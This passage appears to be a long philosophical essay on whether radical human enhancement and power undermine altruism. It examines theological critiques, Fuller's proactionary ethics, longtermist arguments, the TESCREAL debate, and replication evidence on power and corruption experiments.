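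A survey can't settle the metaphysical question of whether the world fundamentally consists of forces, but it could test the factual claim that transhumanists neglect people who can't do much. Researchers could ask transhumanists to divide a health budget between enhancement research and nursing for people with dementia, and compare their answers with other people's.

### Becoming gods, and giving oneself away

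Many Christians who criticise transhumanism also hope to become like God. Athanasius, a fourth-century bishop, wrote that the Son of God became human "to make us God", a transformation theologians call deification, or *theosis*. These critics disagree with transhumanists about how people become like God.

In *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), published with Pope Leo XIV's approval, the International Theological Commission insists that only God can deify people, and calls this deification "the exact opposite of transhumanist self-deification". The commission holds that people receive deification as a gift and become themselves by giving themselves to others, and it quotes the Second Vatican Council's statement that human beings cannot fully find themselves "except through a sincere gift of themselves". On this view, someone who made himself immortal and kept the secret would become less like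 God.

*Antiqua et Nova* (Vatican, 2025), a note on AI, had made a similar argument. It measures a person's perfection by "the depth of their charity", not by how much they know. It also warns that people who treat AI as a substitute for God will really be worshipping humanity, which would then be "enslaved to its own work". In May 2026, Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* added the political worry that people might justify "necessary sacrifices" from the most vulnerable to improve the species, as eugenicists did.

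Most of this is theology, and evidence about enhanced people can't show whether it is better to receive immortality than to take it. But the commission also makes two predictions. One is that the bonds between people may weaken if some no longer share the needs that give rise to hospitals, schools and other institutions. This could well happen, although many people without children pay for schools with little complaint.

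The commission also says that transhumanism risks distracting people from humanity's most urgent problems and diverting resources from those who are suffering now. The second risk depends on how the money would otherwise have been spent, since a billionaire who funds research on ageing might instead have funded malaria nets or bought a yacht.

*Antiqua et Nova* asks whether progress is making people more open to those in need and "readier to give and to aid all". Transhumanists should welcome this test, since an enhancement that had this effect would pass it.

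Religious transhumanists reply that deification can be shared and compassionate, and that technology can be part of how God brings it about. Christian Transhumanism's *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, a response to the encyclical, agrees with much of what Leo wrote and looks forward to humanity becoming more than human through "faith, hope, and love". One reader asked why the wording wasn't "more fully human", since "more than human" makes it sound as if God's creation of humans wasn't enough.

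Mormon transhumanists such as Lincoln Cannon, who devised the New God Argument, belong to a tradition that already teaches that people can become gods. In its statement of belief, their association seeks the exaltation of communities as well as individuals.

This answers the charge of selfishness fairly well, provided that being a god doesn't mean having complete control, because a million people can become wise and immortal together but can't all be omnipotent. It also partly supports the Vatican's position, since love makes this kind of deification good, and the technology would work equally well for people who have no love.

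Christian doctrine supports the religious transhumanists on one point, which is that giving oneself to others doesn't require being weak. In the Gospel story, God has all power and gives himself up anyway. Marta can't give her patients skill she doesn't have. Some theologians hold that becoming like God means emptying oneself of self-centred will and the desire for power. By that standard, she could accept a better memory if she were willing to lose it again for someone else's sake.

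### The self that wants to be enhanced

A Buddhist can object to the wish for mastery without appealing to God. Traditional Buddhist teaching holds that suffering comes from craving, including the craving to go on existing. It also holds that there is no permanent self, and that compassion becomes easier as people stop clinging to the idea of one. Shantideva, an Indian monk of the eighth century, argued that suffering is bad whoever has it, so nobody has a good reason to prevent only their own.

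Radical enhancement looks like bad training for caring about others. Someone who spends a century improving her memory, body and prospects is thinking about herself all that time. Even if she began for her patients' sake, the effort could strengthen the attachment to herself that makes it hard to care about them.

Buddhists have their own reply in the bodhisattva, who vows to seek enlightenment for the sake of all beings and develops extraordinary abilities over many lifetimes in order to help them. Marta's plan is similar but would take much less time. Some Buddhists are transhumanists, including James Hughes, a former monk. Benjamin Ross's *Transhumanism* (2019) profiles several of them and considers how the movement relates to the Buddhist belief that nothing is permanent. Buddhist transhumanists could argue that a longer life leaves more time to practise compassion, and that technology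 might eventually help people become less attached to themselves.

The Buddhist objection implies that people who believe less in a lasting self should be more generous. Shaun Nichols, Nina Strohminger and colleagues tested this in *Death and the Self* (2018) by comparing Tibetan Buddhist monastics with lay Buddhists, Hindus and Westerners. The monastics denied most strongly that the self continues over time, so the researchers expected them to fear death less and be more generous. Instead, the monastics feared death most and were the least willing to give up some extra life of their own so that somebody else could live longer.

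The choice was hypothetical, and the groups differed in many other ways. A Buddhist could also reply that accepting a doctrine about the self is much easier than losing the habit of putting oneself first, which is supposed to take years of meditation, or even several lifetimes.

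## Helping humanity when humanity means its successors

Marta could keep all her concern for others and still become dangerous to her patients, just by deciding that the people, or posthumans, who might live after them matter most. Unlike Jethro Knights, who puts his own power first, she might work herself to exhaustion for beings she will never meet. But she would have an unselfish reason to take power over her patients and use it in ways that are bad for them.

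### The case for taking risks with people

Few writers have accepted harm to living people for humanity's sake as openly as the sociologist Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipińska did in *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014). They build on the proactionary principle, which More proposed in 2004 as the opposite of the precautionary principle. Under More's principle, governments should treat risk as an opportunity instead of trying above all to do no harm. In *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State*, Fuller (2014) compares humanity to a seasoned gambler who keeps raising the stakes but only loses what he can afford.

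On this view, caution is also risky, because a species that doesn't change as the world does may die out. Fuller and Lipinska also have a religious argument. According to David and Meredith, in *Review of Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska The Proactionary Imperative*, they are Unitarian Christians who think that humans have a unique power to understand and remake nature, and should use it to become godlike. David and Meredith reply that Christians have understood godlikeness in many ways, so they need not accept this one.

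Fuller and Lipińska don't trust markets to make access to enhancement fair. They want an equal "right to enhance", and they want people who share particular genes to own those genes jointly and benefit when scientists study them. David and Meredith doubt some of the details but welcome the attempt to make enhancement fair.

A review reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project quotes the authors as acknowledging that proactionaries might favour a revolutionary regime that allowed "many harms along the way", for the sake of lasting benefits to the survivors. The programme would need mass surveillance and experimentation, and many people might turn out to have been "used or sacrificed for science".

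Part of this is reasonable. The proposal would at least let willing volunteers take part in risky research, and Utopia or Dystopia's *God's a Hedge fund Manager, and I'm a Lab Rat* reports that they would be honoured much as soldiers are. A volunteer who risks her life to test a vaccine is an altruist. But when a government uses someone without her agreement, it takes something she hasn't chosen to give.

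Fuller's main answer is to compensate people for the damage, preferably in money, and he thinks the value of a life includes its legacy as well as the living of it. Compensation works for someone who loses a finger but not for someone who dies, though her family might get a pension. If it were based on lost earnings, it would also cost least when the victims were poor, so anyone trying to save money would experiment on poor people first.

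Fuller also says that altruism is "the result if not the intention" of innovation, because a successful invention benefits other people more than it benefits the inventor. That may be true, but an inventor who cares only about money isn't an altruist, however many people she helps. Innovation also harms some people along the way. *Blank and Pitiless*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a later book by Fuller, doubts that workers who died in the early factories would have agreed to die for future generations. We can be glad of what the factories led to without thinking that the owners were entitled to sacrifice those lives.

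### Searle's comparison with Stalin

Fuller (2015) was blunter in *We May Look Crazy to Them, But They Look Like Zombies*, where he argued that people who expect and accept death within a century look like zombies to transhumanists. He listed three ways to deal with zombies: kill them, avoid them or enable them to be fully alive. When readers accused him of justifying genocide, he said the essay was ironic and meant to make transhumanists notice where their ideas might lead. The essay partly supports his explanation, since he wrote that most transhumanists would prefer the third option and ended by asking how to persuade people.

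His comments below the essay were less ironic. He wrote that he was "with Stalin" about omelettes and broken eggs, and that treating the end of suffering as a goal of transhumanism, or even as a constraint on how to pursue it, would basically stop progress.

"Stalinism as Transhumanism", a post on Rick Searle's blog Utopia or Dystopia, responds to Fuller's essays. The Bolshevik leader Leon Trotsky had looked forward to "a higher social biologic type, or, if you please, a superman". Searle thinks that Stalin, often regarded as the less visionary of the two, built the more radical state. Its whole purpose was to modernise ever faster until it reached a new world with a new type of man. Forcing peasants onto collective farms killed at least five million people. Searle reads Fuller as wanting a similar revolutionary vanguard to push society towards a new kind of human being, by violence if necessary.

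Searle also explains where the analogy fails. The Soviets were copying an industrial revolution that had already happened elsewhere, but biotechnology and AI are advancing in many countries at once, so a revolutionary state would have no leading country to catch up with. The Soviets also faced a nobility and clergy who opposed industrial revolution, while opinions about biotechnology and AI don't divide neatly by class or religion. Searle concludes that transhumanists have no use for a revolutionary state. He worries less about organised mass killing than about "sadists and kooks" who might commit random violence in the movement's name.

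The difference also makes Fuller's gamble worse than Stalin's. Stalin knew that factories and tractors worked, whereas nobody has ever seen a posthuman society. In Fuller's favour, he wants governments to publicise the results of experiments and compensate the victims, while Stalin concealed a famine. But in both cases living people suffer for the sake of people who do not yet exist, and others decide how much they suffer.

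Searle was kinder to the book than to the essays, and found it more morally careful than he had expected. But he feared that its programme would turn citizens into "a very sophisticated form of lab rat". He also argued that if weak rules on human experiments sped up medical progress, the Soviet Union or China should have led the world in medicine. The comparison is rough because those countries differed from richer ones in many other ways, but people who want to loosen the rules need some evidence that doing so would help.

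### How large numbers can justify harm

Fuller and Lipińska rely mostly on history and human destiny. A more mathematical argument leads to a similar place:

1. The good of future beings matters as much as the good of people alive now.
2. There could be vastly more of them than there are of us.
3. So even a tiny increase in the chance that they exist and live well is worth more than a great deal of good today.
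4. So we may harm people alive now if that produces such an increase.

Many people accept the first three steps and reject the fourth. Longtermists, who think improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, typically use the first three to argue for preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Preventing these would also help people alive today.

A figure that Bostrom used in 2013 illustrates how strong the argument is. If the Earth supports a billion people for another billion years, about 10¹⁶ people could live on it, which is more than a million for each person alive today. A programme of experiments that killed 1,000 people would then add as many expected lives as it ended if it raised the chance of that future by one in ten trillion.

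Nobody can measure a chance that small, or even tell whether the programme would raise or lower it. Suppose the experiments will either raise or lower the chance by one in a billion, a change worth ten million lives. If Marta thinks they are 50.1% likely to help and 49.9% likely to do harm, she expects to gain 20,000 future lives for 1,000 deaths. If she reverses the two figures, she expects to lose 20,000. Her decision depends on a difference of 0.2 percentage points, and if she wants to run the programme, she will probably judge that it is more likely to help.

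The first step is plausible for people who will exist whatever we do. Nuclear waste that poisons a child in 2300 is as bad for her as it would be for a child today. But if we never create a posthuman, no posthuman misses out, and philosophers disagree about whether making more happy beings is good in itself. The beings must also be able to feel something. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), the philosopher Émile Torres points out that we can't be sure a computer copy of a mind would be conscious. If it weren't, even 10¹⁶ copies wouldn't matter for their own sake.

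The answer also depends on what counts as humanity. Fuller criticises Sorgner for assuming that transhumans must either stay *Homo sapiens* or become another biological species, which would exclude uploaded minds. If the definition covers more kinds of being, someone can do more to existing humans and still say she is helping humanity.

Thinking of humanity as one person makes the problem harder to see. *In Optimism Lies Urgency*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, says that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about threats to humanity's survival, asks readers to imagine the species as a single actor and identify with it. This is a good way to see why extinction would be so bad, and Ord warns people not to abandon their integrity just because the stakes are high. But treating humanity as a single actor makes Fuller's gambler look more sensible than he is, because a gambler can lose and later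 enjoy his own winnings, while humanity's gambles can leave some people with nothing and give the winnings to others.

Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, complains that people who want to keep humanity as it is give future people no voice. He is right that future people can't speak for themselves, but this also means they can't contradict anyone who claims to speak for them. Somebody could therefore invoke them to gain power over the present generation, which is the reverse of Lewis's fear that one generation would gain power over all later ones.

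### What nobody may do to a person

A side constraint, a term the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1974, is a limit on what anyone may do to a person, whatever the benefit to others. Suppose Marta could find a cure for ageing ten years sooner by secretly testing a drug on a hundred patients, twenty of whom would die. Someone who believes in a constraint against killing innocent people can accept the first three steps above and still tell her not to run the test. They would reject the fourth step because, under the constraint, no benefit to others could justify the twenty deaths.

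Fuller uses the term "side constraint" in a much weaker sense than Nozick. In the Breakthrough Institute interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, he says that precaution should be a "side constraint" on innovation, with the burden of proof on those who want to enforce it. Marta's patients would then have to show that her experiment was too dangerous, whereas under Nozick's constraint they could simply refuse.

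Few people think such constraints are absolute. Most would probably agree to kill one innocent person if it were the only way to save a million. That seems sensible, but if large enough numbers can override the constraint, then 10¹⁶ possible lives will exceed any ordinary threshold, even when multiplied by a very small probability. Someone could avoid this by saying that only rescuing people from serious harm, not bringing extra people into existence, can override the constraint. I find this more plausible than an absolute ban, though it leaves hard cases, such as experiments that might prevent a plague in 2300.

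Side constraints also do little to prevent neglect. If Marta spends the hospital's whole budget on a cure for ageing, and patients die of treatable infections, she hasn't killed them or used them in an experiment. To object, we need to say that she owes something to her current patients. Many critics of transhumanism worry about this kind of neglect.

### The TESCREAL critique

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that visions of a posthuman utopia already drive much of the AI industry. In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, they group seven movements under the label TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians hope to bring about the singularity, cosmists want to spread intelligence through space, and Rationalists are an online community devoted to better reasoning, many of whom worry about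 AI. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share many members and ideas, that they descend from eugenics, and that the promise of utopia lets companies excuse the harm they are doing now.

Some transhumanists, including Huxley, do have links to eugenics. In *Proactionary Biology*, a chapter subtitled "Recovering the Science of Eugenics", Fuller and Lipińska (2014) treat history as a series of choices that people could now make differently, though they reject the murderous and oppressive forms of eugenics. But intellectual ancestry is weak evidence about what people want today, since More also descends from this tradition and opposes coercing anyone.

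The label also covers people who disagree on nearly every relevant question. Many effective altruists donate to charities that distribute malaria nets. Some Rationalists want to stop companies from building advanced AI, and others work for those companies. Hughes and Eli Sennesh complained in 2023 that the critique resembles a conspiracy theory and ignores left-wing futurists like themselves. A bundle can be influential without being uniform, but critics then need to show which belief leads to which decision.

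In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) extends the grouping even to the Rationalist blogger Scott Alexander, calling him a "pro-extinctionist" after he opposed a permanent ban on AI smarter than humans. But in the passage Torres quotes, Alexander wants to give scientists the time they need to make such an AI safe. Torres also describes the plan as transforming "those who want to be transformed", which is very different from killing everybody else.

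Torres is more convincing about consent. If AIs ran the world, everyone would have to live under them, including people who had never agreed to it. Torres says approximately all of the world's 8.3 billion people are against this. That can't be quite right, but a large majority may well be opposed, and promising them a wonderful future isn't the same as getting their consent.

### Becker, Thomas and Ćirković's reply

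Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as a physicist, attacks the second step of the argument in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He thinks the promised futures, such as superintelligent AI and cities on Mars, are mostly fantasies that give billionaires an excuse to do as they like. If he is right, the vast numbers of future people will never exist. He also thinks most of our greatest problems are "social problems, requiring social solutions", and that more technology probably won't solve them.

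Alexander Thomas argues in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* (2024) that the movement is closely tied to capitalism and its story of endless progress. This criticism can hold even if everyone means well. Suppose ten companies design posthuman minds, and customers pay for minds that work hard and never complain. A company that spends money on making its minds happy will lose business to the other nine. We could end up with a vast number of successors whose lives are not worth much to them. Governments could change these incentives, though Stalin's rule suggests that abolishing private companies isn't enough to make people safe.

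Ćirković, an astronomer, defends transhumanism against Becker and the critic Adam Kirsch, whose 2023 book *The Revolt Against Humanity* compares transhumanists with environmentalists who would welcome human extinction. Ćirković replies that new forms of life don't have to wipe out old ones. Bacteria survived the arrival of complex cells, and birds flourished alongside mammals. He says most transhumanists don't consider the extinction of ordinary humans necessary, inevitable or desirable.

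This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that wanting successors means wanting extinction, but it is less reassuring as a forecast. The Neanderthals and many large animals disappeared after modern humans arrived. Bacteria could survive us because we live in such different ways, but posthumans might want the same land and energy that we do. Ćirković also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says that AIs would be our descendants and that natural selection "does not approve" of favouring our own generation over them. But few people object morally to contraception on the grounds that natural selection works against it.

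Ćirković accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligent AI impossible while demanding regulation to stop companies from building it, and by calling space settlement impossible while warning that it will waste resources. These positions can be consistent, because trying to build something impossible can still do harm, as when someone ruins his family by trying to build a perpetual-motion machine.

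Ćirković's reply to Becker about Mars is stronger. Becker argues that even after an asteroid strike like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs, people would have a better chance on Earth than in the Mars base Elon Musk wants to build, because the base would depend on supplies from Earth. Ćirković answers that a colony might start out dependent and become self-sufficient later. Engineers would have to estimate how long that would take, and the answer affects how much spending on a colony is justified today.

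Both men speculate about motives, which doesn't help settle whether Mars is habitable. Ćirković finds Becker's tone conspiratorial, but then accuses him of stoking jealousy of Silicon Valley and seeming nostalgic for governments that imposed equality by force.

### What Thiel and Musk said

Some people seem to want machines to replace us. Torres quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who says he meets many people in AI who believe "it would be good to wipe out people". This account is second-hand and doesn't show how common the view is. In 2025, the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella held a symposium in San Francisco called "Worthy Successor: AI and the Future After Humankind". The title suggests that AI will succeed humanity but leaves open what would happen to humans.

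Critics often cite the investor Peter Thiel. In June 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated, said he didn't know, and remarked that the question implied many others. Douthat then asked whether the human race should survive, and Thiel said yes. He added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Later he said he would rather keep his body than become a computer program.

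Torres infers that Thiel, like other transhumanists, apparently hopes to create a new species that would "take over and rule the world". Thiel didn't say that in the exchange Torres quotes. Douthat had just been talking about successor species and merging with machines, so Thiel may have hesitated because he wasn't sure whether radically changed people would count as the human race. Most people would still have answered more quickly. A more useful question would have been what he would give up to let people who refuse to change go on living as they do now.

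Musk's statement is shorter and harder to interpret. In August 2014, he wrote that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recalls. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to a larger program. On 5 October 2026, he wrote that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

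*Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* (Pearl, 2026) reported that Musk had adopted President Trump's new name for AI the day before. Another user then pointed out that Musk had used the term in 2014. The bootloader post was a comment on that, so he may have been partly joking about his own old line. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that Musk was "ready to replace humans with machines", and Dean Ball of OpenAI took him to mean that we are building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that Musk still had concerns about AI safety.

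A bootloader's only purpose is to start something else, so someone who really thought of humanity as a bootloader would have little reason to protect people once the machines were running. Still, Musk's sentence doesn't imply that people should die, and a computer normally keeps its bootloader so that it can start up again. We could learn more about whether Musk thinks of humanity this way from what he does when keeping people safe would slow the machines down.

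## Does having power make people care less about others?

People who sacrifice patients for the sake of posthumans have an argument for doing so. But if the corruption claim is true, power alone would make Marta care less about her patients, whatever she believed about the future.

Psychologists have tested this in the laboratory since 1972, when David Kipnis put students in charge of workers in a simulated business. Students who could reward and punish their workers rated the workers' performance lower and kept more distance from them. Many later experiments seemed to support his findings and Lord Acton's claim that power tends to corrupt. But other researchers repeated one of the best-known experiments and did not get the same result. In the most careful experiments, the evidence that powerful people behave worse is stronger than the evidence that they care less about others.

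### Approach and inhibition

The most influential explanation comes from Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003), in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*. Their theory runs roughly as follows:

1. Powerful people get more rewards and more freedom, while people without power face more threats, punishments and constraints.
2. Rewards and freedom put people into a state of "approach", in which they go after what they want.
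3. Threats and constraints put people into a state of "inhibition", in which they hold back and watch for trouble.
4. So powerful people should feel better, notice rewards more, make snap judgments and act with less restraint.

Keltner and colleagues add that power leads people to focus on how others can serve their goals. A ward doctor who needs a porter's goodwill has a reason to notice that the porter looks tired, but the hospital director may notice only whether the trolleys arrive on time.

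The theory implies that power removes some of people's inhibitions, not that it gives them bad desires. The effect therefore depends on what a person already wanted to do. Someone with fewer inhibitions might grab the last piece of cake, or be the first to help a stranger who has fainted. So the theory is compatible with power making kind people kinder, although psychologists have mostly used it to predict the opposite.

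The theory is about power over others. According to Psych Safety's summary, *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, it defines power as a relative capacity to change other people's states by giving or withholding resources or by punishing them. But the theory's second step refers only to rewards and freedom, and someone who never falls ill and thinks twice as fast would have plenty of both without giving anyone orders.

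### Seeing another person's point of view

The best-known experiments are in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, which Adam Galinsky and three colleagues published in 2006. In the first, 57 students wrote about a time when they had power over someone, or a time when someone had power over them. They then drew a capital E on their foreheads. About 33% of those who had recalled having power drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of the others.

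In another of the experiments, 42 students did the same writing exercise and then read about a colleague who has a bad meal at a restaurant a friend recommended and emails the friend that it was "marvelous, just marvelous". The students knew this was sarcastic, but the friend didn't. Students who had recalled having power were more likely to assume that the friend would spot the sarcasm, as if everyone knew what they knew. The difference was 0.77 standard deviations, which is large for a short writing exercise.

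The effect in the restaurant experiment disappeared in a much bigger sample. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole et al., 2016) repeated the experiment at about 20 sites with 2,969 people, following a preregistered plan. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations, and only one site found a significant effect. The forehead test has also replicated poorly. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) repeated it in person and online and found an overall odds ratio of 0.85, where 1 would mean no difference. The original percentages give a ratio of about 3.6, or 0.28 if inverted, and both are well outside the new study's margin of error, 0.55 to 1.33.

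The writing exercise itself may be the problem, because remembering a day when you were in charge may not be much like being in charge. Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015) re-examined a claim that feeling powerful makes people better at golf and darts, and found little or no effect on motor skill in 603 people. Sturm and Antonakis (2015) review the field in *Interpersonal Power* and also warn that participants may guess how powerful people are supposed to behave and then act that way.

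Many of these experiments also lack a neutral group. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, in *Low power individuals in social power research* (2018), point out that researchers often compare powerful people only with powerless ones. A difference between the two groups could mean that power made people careless or that powerlessness made them unusually attentive. Marta is an ordinary doctor who would become more powerful, so we could learn much about her only from experiments that compare powerful people with ordinary ones.

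The experiments people most often cite for the claim that power makes us less aware of what others think and feel now provide very little support for it. This doesn't show that real power has no such effect, because running a ministry for a decade is very different from a student's ten minutes of writing about power.

### Listening to someone suffer

People can fail to notice what others think and still care about them. *Power, Distress, and Compassion* (Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues, 2008) looked at caring more directly. The researchers put 118 students into same-sex pairs of strangers, and each student told the other about something that had caused them great emotional pain in the past five years. The researchers recorded the listeners' heartbeats and asked both people how they felt.

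Listeners who saw themselves as having little power felt more distress and compassion when the speaker was more upset, but those who saw themselves as powerful did not. The powerful listeners' heart rhythms suggested that they were calming themselves down as the speaker's distress increased. Independent raters judged the stories told to these listeners to be, if anything, more intense, so milder stories don't explain the difference.

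The more powerful listeners were also no worse at recognising distress. The correlation between how upset the speakers were and how upset the listeners thought they were was 0.22 for the more powerful half and 0.24 for the less powerful half. But the powerful listeners were less interested in getting to know the other person. When the researchers took this into account, the link between the speaker's distress and the less powerful listeners' feelings disappeared. On this account, powerful people understand that someone is suffering, but they need other people less and so put less effort into relationships with them.

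This would be worrying if power had caused it, but the researchers didn't give anybody power. They used a questionnaire that asked students how far they agreed with statements such as "I can get others to do what I want". A student who agrees strongly may be confident, domineering or just popular, and any of these might explain why she has little interest in befriending a stranger. The result could mean that power makes people care less about others, but it fits equally well if people who already care less are more likely to gain power.

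The experiment also measured what people felt, not whether they helped. A surgeon who shares her patient's panic isn't much use to him, so most of us would prefer one who could calm herself down. It would be a worse sign if she also lost her compassion, as the powerful listeners' answers suggest they did, but she might still treat him just as well out of duty.

A field experiment comes closer to comparing people with their earlier selves. Foulk's *Being the boss* followed 108 managers and leaders over ten workdays. On half of the days they did an exercise that made them feel powerful, and on the others they did a neutral one. On their powerful days they reported treating other people worse, and also thought that other people were ruder to them. Selection can't explain this, because the study compared each manager's powerful days with the same manager's neutral days. But it relies on the managers'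 accounts of their own behaviour, and on the same general method of making people feel powerful that has proved unreliable elsewhere.

### Leaders who divide real money

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), avoided most of these problems by randomly assigning people real power over real money. In their first experiment, 162 Swiss business students became leaders of either one or three followers and decided how much they and their followers would be paid. A leader could keep the default split, give up a little so that everyone earned the same, or take an "antisocial" option that gained her 50 points and cost her followers 60. Some leaders also had a "very antisocial" option, which gained them 150 points and cost their followers 180.

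Among leaders with one follower and no extra option, an estimated 39% chose to enrich themselves in one of these ways. The figure was 61% with three followers, 59% with the extra option and 78% with both.

The second experiment followed 168 leaders through 15 decisions. Beforehand, everyone said which option a responsible leader should choose, and only about 3% picked the antisocial one. The researchers announced this result to the whole group. They then gave some leaders two more followers after five decisions, and access to the very antisocial option after ten. Among leaders who had said that a responsible leader wouldn't take the antisocial option, 81% of those with extra power took it or the very antisocial one at least once, compared with 53% of those who had only one follower throughout.

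This experiment is good evidence that power leads people to behave worse. The researchers assigned power by lot, so selection can't explain the difference, and the leaders could earn up to $98, a lot for a student. Leaders who scored higher for honesty on a personality test took less at the start, but their behavior worsened with extra power at about the same rate as everyone else's.

It is weaker evidence that they cared less. The payoffs changed along with the power:

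| Option in the second experiment | Leader gains | Each follower loses | All followers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antisocial, one follower | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Antisocial, three followers | 50 | 20 | 60 |
| Very antisocial, three followers | 150 | 60 | 180 |

Suppose a leader's rule is never to take more than 40 points from anyone. She refuses the antisocial option when she has one follower but accepts it when she has three, because each then loses only 20. Her concern for each follower hasn't changed. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that politicians who raid public funds also take only a little from each taxpayer.

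A second leader might value a clear conscience at 80 points, so she turns down 50 points and accepts 150. She hasn't become worse, because she would always have accepted more than 80 and nobody had offered that much before. Bendahan and colleagues assume that power makes breaking a rule less uncomfortable, but a leader whose discomfort never changed could make the same choices. The difference hardly matters to followers, who lose the money either way, but it does affect the remedy. A leader with a fixed threshold needs someone to keep temptation away from her, while one whose conscience is weakening needs to leave office.

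Some evidence suggests that power also changes the person. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, in *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019), repeated the set-up with 177 leaders and also measured how they reasoned about moral problems outside the game. Leaders with three followers relied less on principles such as justice and the common good than leaders with one. They had nothing to gain by reasoning worse about these problems, so a fixed price can't explain the difference. The extra payout option again made leaders more selfish, but not through their reasoning. It would be surprising if having two more followers for a few minutes changed someone's moral outlook, and the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

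In Bendahan's second experiment, power affected leaders with high testosterone more than twice as strongly as those with low testosterone. Mead (2018) followed this up by proposing that narcissism connects power to corruption, and found that power increased the exploitative, entitled part of narcissism among people with high testosterone. If these findings hold, testing candidates for power for high testosterone might be more useful than asking them whether they are honest. But 168 leaders is a small sample for detecting which kinds of people power affects most, so the findings about honesty and testosterone are less secure than the main result.

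In experiments, more power doesn't always make people more selfish. Michel Handgraaf and colleagues (2008) had people propose how to split money with someone who could reject the offer, and varied how much damage a rejection would do. Giurge and colleagues report that proposers with more power were more selfish, but that the effect shrank when the other person was completely powerless. Perhaps people feel responsible for someone who is helpless, but not for someone weak who can still bargain. The finding is nearly the reverse of Acton's view of absolute power. But it shouldn't reassure us much, because slave owners had almost complete power over other people and rarely treated them with consideration.

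### Are rich people meaner?

Wealth and social class are imperfect substitutes for power, but they are tempting to use because there is much more data about them. A retired dentist may be rich and have no authority over anyone, while a badly paid prison guard controls when prisoners can eat.

In 2012, Paul Piff and colleagues reported seven studies in which people of higher class behaved less ethically. In one, observers watched 274 vehicles at a junction near San Francisco. Drivers of the most expensive-looking cars cut in front of others about 30% of the time, compared with less than 10% for the cheapest-looking. In another study, the researchers made some students feel high in the social order by asking them to compare themselves with people at the very bottom. These students then took about twice as many sweets from a jar supposedly meant for children.

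*A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class* (Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015) found roughly the opposite in eight studies with large, representative samples from many countries. Higher-class people were more likely to give to charity, gave a larger share of their income, volunteered more and were more trustworthy in a game with a stranger. Most of this evidence came from surveys, and rich people may exaggerate their generosity more than poor people do. But the researchers did not find higher-class people to be less generous overall in any of the studies.

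James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop avoided the problem of exaggeration by not telling people that they were in an experiment. They deliberately misdelivered envelopes to rich and poor households in a Dutch city to see who would send them on. Some envelopes visibly contained cash, and others contained money that only the addressee could use. In the version they published in 2021, rich households returned substantially more of the envelopes than poor ones.

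An earlier version of their paper gives the best explanation. Poor households needed the cash more and had more pressing worries than delivering somebody else's post. After the economists accounted for this, they found that rich and poor cared equally about the addressee, and the rich just had more money. That fits the argument from abundance, which holds that people help more when they have to give up less to do so. It also means the experiment is not evidence that rich people are more altruistic, in the sense of giving up something that matters to them.

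*Social class and prosociality* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, is the largest attempt to settle the dispute. It tests whether people with less money help others more because they rely on one another when things go wrong, or people with more money help more because they can afford to. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025), whose researchers led the work, it combines 471 studies of 2.34 million people and finds that higher-class people are slightly more prosocial. This held for children, adolescents and adults, and whether researchers measured class objectively or asked people to rank themselves.

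Occupational prestige is probably the measure of class closest to power. Its correlation with helpful behaviour was 0.115 when helping cost money or goods and 0.045 when it didn't. Even the larger correlation explains only about 1% of the differences in how helpful people are, so you can't predict much better whether somebody will help you by knowing that she is a judge. NDTV's *Can Money Buy Morality?* (2025) reports a similarly modest link between wealth and helping in a separate study of more than 80,000 people in 76 countries.

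Both predictions could be partly right. Someone with little money may be more willing to help a neighbour in person but less able to donate. We can't tell from either result how becoming rich would change a particular person, because people who differ in wealth also differ in upbringing, education and much else. But if money reliably made people callous, we would expect richer people to be more callous on average, and among the 2.34 million people studied, they weren't.

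### Does power bring out what was already there?

The averages could also hide two opposite effects. Suppose power makes everyone act more on the motives they already have. Of a hundred volunteers, 70 are inclined to favour themselves and take £2 more with power than without it, while the 30 inclined to favour others take £2 less. On average, the volunteers take 80p more each. A researcher looking only at that average would conclude that power makes people more selfish, although it made 30 of the volunteers more generous.

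Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh tested this idea in 2001. They distinguished people with a "communal" orientation, who respond mainly to others' needs, from people with an "exchange" orientation, who keep track of what each side owes. In one experiment, students sat either in a professor's chair behind the desk or in a visitor's chair in front of it. They then chose exercises from a set and left the rest for another student, who was supposedly running late. In the professor's chair, communal students took on more of the work and exchange-oriented students took on less.

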